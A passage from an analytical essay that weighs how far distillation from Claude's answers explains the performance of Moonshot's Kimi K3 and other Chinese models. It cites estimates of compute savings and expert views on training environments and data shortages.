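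Huang's explanation and Anthropic's accusation can both be true. The techniques he listed mainly make pretraining and running a model cheaper, while developers use answers collected from other models mainly in post-training. A lab could design an excellent architecture and still use Claude's answers to teach the model to write code.

Several people with no stake in Moonshot think that distillation can't be the main explanation for K3's performance. Shortly after the model came out, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw little evidence for the American claims and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked K3 because he thinks open-weight models reduce the return on frontier research. Yet according to Li, he accepted that distillation could not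 account for its performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies complaining about distillation.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's performance but was "nothing close to the whole story". He thought K3 performed about as well as one would expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index also fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and a dramatic gain from Fable in the weeks before release should have put it above that trend. But the earlier models may have used distillation too, so the trend can't show what Chinese progress would look like without it.

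K3's weaknesses give some support to the other side. AISI found that it was far behind the frontier at hacking, and it was also weak at mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes these as possible signs of reliance on distillation. Presumably, a student model does well where it has plenty of a teacher's answers and badly where it doesn't. American providers block many requests about hacking, so a developer that relied on them would have fewer answers on that subject to train on. This would also explain why Chinese models trail by six or seven months at hacking and about three in general. Another possible explanation is that a lab spent its limited computing power on coding, which customers pay for. Blocked requests are less likely to explain the weakness in mathematics, since providers have no reason to refuse to solve equations.

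Ho made the most careful estimate of how much computing power distillation saves a developer that has far less than its rivals. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, they matched the scores of models with several times more pretraining on one science test and over a hundred times more on a mathematics test. Single tests exaggerate the benefit, though, and Ho estimated a "several-fold" saving for broad ability. Distillation doesn't take much text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

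A saving of that size would narrow the gap but not close it. A developer with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power that needs only a third of the usual amount for the same work, because it distils, would compete as though it had three-tenths. Ho doubts that distillation is worth a full factor of ten, and warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests and worse in general use. On these figures, stopping distillation completely would set a Chinese lab back considerably, while stopping only part of it would set the lab back much less.

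Lambert thinks even that overstates it. In February he wrote in Interconnects that he would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in the post-training of Chinese models. He pointed out that adding a teacher model's answers to a training pipeline is a research problem in itself, and that researchers have seen some teachers make their students worse. Anthropic's September counts, published after he wrote, were about twelve times as large as those he had.

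Lambert has since pointed to another source of progress, the practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and labs slightly behind them, often in China, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Closing Claude accounts does not stop these purchases. If Lambert is right about how much the environments matter, some of the progress that American companies attribute to distillation came from buying them.

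Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026. He thinks they distil because they are short of good data. China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade training material, and one team told him it had tried Chinese suppliers and found their quality poor. The shortage is worst for start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance get usage data from their other businesses, so he expects them to depend on distillation much less.

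On this view, a complete cutoff would set the start-ups back only temporarily, because data work needs little capital or technology and Chinese suppliers would appear once the labs were willing to pay them. Xu suggests that Washington might do better to let some distillation continue, since a model trained only on another model's answers stays behind it. But Chinese labs also have their models practise against tests, and Xu concedes that capable people can use what they were taught to overtake their teacher.

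His division between start-ups and large companies has not held up well, because Anthropic has since named Alibaba as by far the largest collector and has also accused Xiaomi. Either large companies need answers from American models more than he thought, or they collect them because it is cheap and helps a little.

Comparing developers measures the effect of distillation better than tracking the overall gap does. ByteDance appears neither in Anthropic's counts nor on the agencies' list. If collected answers matter a lot and the safeguards keep improving, Zhipu and Moonshot should fall behind ByteDance over the next few releases. The computing rule will complicate the comparison more for Moonshot, which trains on rented chips abroad, than for Zhipu, which has been moving to Huawei chips.
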